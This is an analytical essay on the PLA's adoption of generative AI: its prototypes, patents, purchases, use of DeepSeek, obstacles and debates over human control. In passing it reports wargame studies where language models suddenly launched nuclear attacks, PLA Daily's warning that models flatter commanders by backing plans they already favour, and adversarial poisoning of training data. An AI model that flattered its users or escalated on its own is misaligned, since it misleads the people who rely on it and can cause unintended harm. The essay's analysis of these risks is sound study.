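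Cheung gives two of the sample questions. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work correctly and Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave the deeper answer to a question about measuring a weapon's contribution to combat power. These examples suggest that the model learned something about military subjects from its training, but both questions could be answered from reference material. They don't test whether ChatBIT could reconcile two conflicting reports or recognise a planted story. Its developers believed it was ready to answer military questions and analyse situations, but this comparison is weak support for that conclusion.

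Cheung also mentions a claim of roughly 90% of the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but that figure is for Vicuna. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on military questions, which doesn't show that ChatBIT is close to GPT-4 in general.

### The People's Armed Police prototype

A team at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force for internal security, built a system closer to the command proposal. *Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao et al., 2024) describes a virtual staff officer called Aiwu that takes spoken orders. The team designed it around the OODA loop for tactical command and a longer cycle of planning, preparation, execution and assessment for higher levels.

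The system first converts a commander's speech to text. The language model picks out the task, the people and the place, and a human confirms that these are correct. The model then calls on smaller specialised programs and databases, for example to plan a route, and uses their results to write a report with a recommended plan. The authors thought a large model could not handle complex military planning on its own, so they used it mainly as an interface to other software.

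A person confirms what the commander asked for before the system consults the databases. In the invented fuel example, this check would catch a wrong battalion or deadline, but not the old report about the bridge, which would come from those databases.

Cui and colleagues describe one test, an earthquake relief mission. Aiwu had to find nearby rescue forces, work out routes and write a plan for moving them. The team used public information and military information with the sensitive details removed. They report that the system produced a plan, but give no error rate or comparison with human staff. They conclude that the test showed, to a certain extent, that the approach was feasible, and admit that their training data was small and not of high quality. Cheung's statement that Aiwu can carry out diverse tasks under challenging conditions goes well beyond these results.

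The team picked GLM-6B, a Chinese model with six billion parameters, partly because it could run on a closed network, and tried it on two graphics cards. They knew that a model this small had a weak memory and that leading instructions could easily mislead it. Larger commercial models were available online, but they gave different answers to the same question, and direct military questions could trigger their safety filters. The team classed Llama as a model outside China's control, a concern that had not stopped the ChatBIT team from using it.

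Both prototypes run on models that are small and old by 2026 standards, so their weaknesses are a poor guide to what Chinese military software can do now.

### Patents, purchases and DeepSeek

In her June 2025 study, Haver searched patent applications, procurement records, company documents and articles for signs that the PLA and China's defence industry had moved from writing about generative AI to developing products. The patent applications show organisations working on specific tasks, mostly in preparing intelligence.

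| Filed | Applicant | Proposed use | Models mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | War Research Institute, Academy of Military Sciences | Turning online reports of political and economic events into structured data | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| September 2024 | Systems Engineering Institute, Academy of Military Sciences | Summarising open-source intelligence cheaply | Models from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Chinese developers |
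| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Processing satellite imagery | Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama |
| October 2024 | Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China | Supporting every stage of intelligence work and military decisions | ChatGLM, a Chinese model family |
| December 2024 | Military Science Information Research Center, Academy of Military Sciences | Writing Chinese news briefs from English-language websites | Llama, BLOOM and several Chinese models |

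The ordnance academy of NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer, filed the most ambitious patent application. It proposed training a military model on public material, reports from human agents, intercepted signals, satellite and map data, and technical intelligence. Military specialists would check part of the training data, and a separate database would supply the latest intelligence. Ready-made prompts would assign the model a role, such as tactical analyst or commander's adviser. China's patent office granted the patent in May 2025, but that doesn't prove that the invention works or that anyone has built it.

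The December application is more modest and easier to believe. Its first-named inventor, Geng Guotong, is also one of ChatBIT's authors, so at least one member of that group seems to have continued the same kind of work. The application's tasks, translating and summarising foreign news, are close to those of the peacetime assistant that Mao had described twenty months earlier.

Purchases are better evidence than patents. Haver found hundreds of probable references to generative AI in procurement records, mostly from late 2023 onwards, but only three likely cases of buying or seeking it for intelligence. One was an April 2025 request for software to collect and translate internet data, answer questions about it and write reports. Another was a system to spot early signs of infectious disease online. In the third, a state shipbuilding institute wanted tools for preparing technical documents,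 with an apparent connection to OpenAI's technology. Fifteen more projects were plausible, but the documents were too vague to confirm them.

All three likely cases involve collecting and processing information, so they support the intelligence proposal much more than the command one. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026) does show that the PLA asked suppliers for AI decision-support systems in 2023 and 2024, though such systems do not necessarily use generative AI.

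Companies make larger claims. DataExa, a Chinese defence contractor, advertises a "Tianji" military model for more than 70 uses, including combat command and control of drone swarms, and says it can check whether intelligence is authentic. Haver did not test such claims and warns that sellers have good reason to exaggerate their products' abilities and play down their faults.

The PLA quickly took up models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. The first procurement document to mention DeepSeek appeared in February. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and defence-industry records, many more than to other Chinese models such as ChatGLM and Alibaba's Qwen. Some of the references come from the same documents, so the number of projects is smaller.

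The records don't show whether the PLA was using DeepSeek for intelligence. Haver judges that it probably was, based on claims by TRS, a Chinese data company. TRS built an open-source intelligence model on DeepSeek's technology and listed "multiple defense departments", the PLA's National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology among its customers. These claims come from the seller, though they are fairly specific. TRS also advertises a DeepSeek-based model for simulating wars and supporting high-level military decisions, but it doesn't name a military customer for it.

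Haver leaves open how far the PLA will go in adopting generative AI and whether its intelligence analysis will improve. Much depends on how honestly the PLA judges its own trials. If officers report a poor trial as a success, the PLA could adopt the software widely and end up with worse intelligence than before. If they are too cautious, it could abandon tools that would have helped.

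## Why the Chinese writers expected slow adoption

Baughman's main Chinese source on the obstacles is an essay by Shen Zhengzheng and Shu Zhe, who gave three reasons why software like ChatGPT would be slow to reach the PLA's combat units. China has little combat data to train it on. The data it has is poorly labelled, and tuning a model takes a lot of money and computing power. Soldiers also have little reason to trust a model whose reasoning they cannot inspect.

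### Data, tuning and trust

Chinese writers were already complaining about combat data before ChatGPT was released. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET study of Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, found many of the same worries. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real combat, so a system trained on data from them may behave differently in a war. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy also wrote that some military data was still on paper and that staff seldom digitised it, which introduced errors and kept other parts of the armed forces from training their systems on it.

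Fighting a war would not necessarily solve the problem. Some of the Chinese writers Bresnick cites doubted that anyone could reliably label data from a battle, for example by marking a radar trace as a fishing boat rather than a frigate, when the situation is confused and the enemy is trying to deceive. But labelling is a bigger problem for software that recognises targets than for a language model, which learns mostly from unlabelled text. ChatBIT's developers, for instance, made do with dialogues from the internet.

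Baughman's passage on tuning uses the phrase "human-in-the-loop", which is easy to misread. In debates about weapons, it usually means that a person must approve an action before a machine takes it. In machine learning, it can also mean that people rate or correct a model's answers during training, as OpenAI had them do for ChatGPT. The passage appears to be about training, because the complaint is that too few professional users have interacted with the models. Air & Space Forces Magazine uses the phrase to mean human oversight and says PLA writers want it because they fear losing control of AI. Many of them do want oversight, but Baughman's passage is poor evidence of that.

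Whether the PLA lacks a safeguard or feedback from users affects how fast it can adopt the software. It can wait until a safeguard is ready, but officers have to use the software before they can give feedback on it.

A language model is hard to trust because its answers come from calculations on billions of numbers, which nobody can follow the way they can follow the argument in a staff paper. Some of the Chinese writers Bresnick studied feared that people would therefore reject the machine's recommendations. Others feared that people would rely on the machine too much and escalate a conflict unintentionally.

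Zeng Zilin, whom Baughman also cites, warned that an enemy could poison training data by planting false material where a developer is likely to collect it. The finished model might then repeat the falsehood or fail on a particular subject. A model trained on internet dialogues, like ChatBIT, is exposed to this risk. The Chinese writers Bresnick cites added that the more data an armed force holds, the harder that data is to protect, so collecting more to make up for a shortage also gives an enemy more chances to tamper with it.

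Jia Lili and Yue Fan raised the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. An army that puts a language model in its command posts may discover the model's faults only when its staff can no longer work without it. This is a better reason to start small than to wait, since an army that waits finds out little about the faults unless it can learn from someone else's mistakes.

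### Censorship and chips

Baughman adds two obstacles of his own: the Communist Party's censorship and American controls on exports of advanced chips.

His evidence on censorship is the Interim Measures, which he had translated that summer. Article 4 requires generative AI to follow "socialist core values" and bans content that incites people to subvert state power. He also repeats a Chinese chief executive's joke that the country's language models cannot count to ten, because they would have to say eight and nine and so allude to the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Companies had good reason to be nervous, since the Chinese chatbot ChatYuan went offline within three days of its release, after it listed the country's economic problems and named Russia as the aggressor in Ukraine, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review.

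But the Interim Measures do not appear to bind the PLA's internal systems. Article 2 limits them to services offered to the public within China, and the law firm Han Kun (2023) reads it as excluding research and internal applications. The government's draft of April 2023 went beyond public services, and regulators deliberately narrowed it after a consultation. A model that summarises intelligence on a closed military network is not a public service, so Article 4 is weak evidence that the PLA will be slow to adopt one.

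Censorship could still affect the PLA indirectly. Chinese companies build their main models for the public, and a military team that adapts one may inherit its gaps and refusals. The PLA also has its own political discipline, which doesn't depend on an internet regulation. The effect would vary by task. A model's refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests wouldn't hinder an engineer asking about a satellite's battery, but an intelligence analyst asking about the causes of the war in Ukraine might get a misleading answer. Baughman later told the magazine that there was "a party problem", but he did not expect it to affect "pure engineering or technical applications", which include much of what he lists under logistics and space.

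A shortage of chips could slow adoption because generative AI needs immense computing power and US controls limit the chips that China can buy. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that China has workarounds and has long been trying to build its own chip industry. It also cites Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, on corruption. Allen had written that much of the Chinese government's money for AI went to firms with better political connections than technical skills, and that sanctions could make this worse by shielding those firms from foreign competition.

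By late 2026, Chinese models were close behind the leading American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long models that anyone can download took to match the earlier scores of the best closed models. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report had put the lag of Chinese models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The PLA can run a model like Kimi on its own network, so chip controls have not denied it access to a strong model.

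China is still short of computing power. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much as Chinese ones, according to the translator's introduction to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. The shortage may limit how widely the PLA can use a good model more than it limits the PLA's ability to get one.

### Two surveys of Chinese opinion

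Baughman's eleven articles are too few to show how common such doubts were. Two larger surveys are a better guide, although their findings seem at first to conflict.

Bresnick read 130 journal articles and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. One group at Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. The experts also complained about problems that a better language model would not fix: poor sensors, insecure networks, weak testing, and communications that might not carry enough data in a major war.

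Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss barriers, so they cannot show what share of Chinese experts were pessimistic. He also treated recommendations for future work as evidence of present weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a writer's career. This is a sensible way to read censored writing, but he may have read some routine calls for research as admissions of failure. Bresnick warns that the writers may not know about the PLA's latest systems, or may not be free to discuss them.

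*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) surveys every article on military theory that PLA Daily printed in 2023, about 370. Takagi is a Japanese army colonel, and the US National Defense University's press published his article. Of the articles surveyed, 132 mentioned intelligentization or the military use of AI. The most popular application was decision-making, with 40 articles.

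The Chinese writers discussed dangers such as weapons that escape control, biased training data, unintended first strikes, and fighting that moves too fast for political leaders to stop. Some wrote that ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects outside its training data and could not be updated in real time. Takagi concludes that the PLA is pursuing AI despite the dangers because it expects AI to bring new forms of war. Some of the writers expected AI to first help commanders study past wars, then write whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions in combat.

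Takagi illustrates the thinking with early twentieth-century London, which could not get rid of the manure from its 300,000 horses until cars replaced them. Many of the problems of conventional warfare might disappear in the same way. But the comparison assumes that the new technology will work well enough to replace the old, which sceptics doubt.

The two surveys disagree less than they seem to. The writers Bresnick surveyed also appeared to favour developing military AI, which they saw as the PLA's best chance of winning future wars. Much of the difference comes from the writers and their audiences. Specialists writing for each other describe faults that need fixing, while essayists in PLA Daily argue about the future of war. Takagi counts the articles that propose each main use of AI but not those that contain warnings, so his survey cannot show whether proposals or warnings were more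 common.

### Human control after 2023

Baughman also cites Hu Xiaofeng, the wargame designer, who insisted that humans must stay in control. Chinese military writers often repeat this principle but do not always mean the same thing by it.

On New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily recommended that "humans plan and AI executes", according to Daily Excelsior's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield, Chinese military warns its forces*. PLA Daily thought that AI's answers often lacked originality, as The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) also reported. Its recommendation almost reverses the 2023 command proposal, in which software drafts the plans. Both keep some human control, but neither necessarily requires a person to approve each strike.

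Three weeks later, in their essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Hu and Rong Ming acknowledged that AGI would lose much of its power to deter if commanders kept the authority to fire, but that giving up this authority would let machines decide who lives and who dies. They mentioned wargame research in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture. They also warned that better predictions could make leaders overconfident, and that AGI might favour the attacker so strongly that striking first would look like the best defence.

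Hu and Rong, two professors at the PLA's highest academy, concluded that AI must remain subject to human control, but they also wanted the PLA to embrace AGI boldly. They did not assume that armed forces would wait for a technology to become trustworthy. They thought it very likely that immature AGI weapons would reach the battlefield because some countries, which they did not name, would be technically behind others.

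Official statements in 2026 were similarly mixed. On 11 March, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that humans must remain in charge of military AI and that algorithms should not control life and death. He was answering a question about American operations against Venezuela and Iran, so his statement was at least partly a criticism of the United States. Six weeks later, in its appeal for faster adoption, PLA Daily said the Iran campaign showed AI-driven warfare at a "turning point". Liu reports that the newspaper described the campaign as the first in which AI had been part of the entire cycle of operations.

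PLA Daily then warned about "AI sycophancy" in June. According to Liu's summary, the newspaper argued that a commander who already favours a plan may get an assessment that supports it and omits the alternatives, making miscalculation and unnecessary losses more likely. It blamed how developers train models, including their use of human feedback.

That complicates the remedy implied by the 2023 complaint about tuning, which is more feedback from professional users. Their feedback would teach a model about military work, but officers may give higher marks to answers that agree with them or, in a strict hierarchy, to answers their superior would like. Other militaries could face the same problem. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in the Netherlands, where the army is developing its own chatbot, warns of it in the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* and recommends better design and better training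 for users.

### Has caution slowed the PLA down?

Baughman concluded that the PLA would not use generative AI more comprehensively on the battlefield "until they can fully trust the technology". Later evidence contradicts this if it means that the PLA would hold back from generative AI altogether. Haver judges that the PLA has probably bought generative AI tools for intelligence work. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes university-affiliated researchers building military intelligence models on DeepSeek. Even PLA Daily's June warning describes generative AI as moving rapidly into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming.

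Baughman's sentence is easier to defend if it applies only to comprehensive use in combat, since the known prototypes and purchases don't show the PLA relying on a language model to run a battle. But they also don't show that mistrust is the reason. Cost, a shortage of chips, secrecy rules or the limits of the software could each have prevented such use.

The people who write about the risks are often developing the technology themselves. In *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2024) discuss the challenges of using large models and also design military tasks for them. They work at the People's Armed Police engineering university that produced Aiwu, and two of them appear to have helped build it. When developers like these list obstacles, they are partly planning their own work, and perhaps also arguing for more funding.

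Caution may have had more influence on which uses came first. The three likely purchases for intelligence work are mostly for tasks where a person can check the result against the original. This pattern fits an army worried about trust, but it would also fit one that simply bought what already worked.

Armies don't fully trust their equipment. They decide what failure rate they can accept and test whether the equipment meets that standard. A record of the PLA rejecting or delaying a system after such a test would be much better evidence of caution in practice than another essay. The Chinese writers Bresnick studied thought the PLA's standards and testing were too weak. If they were right, the PLA might not know when a model was reliable enough to use.
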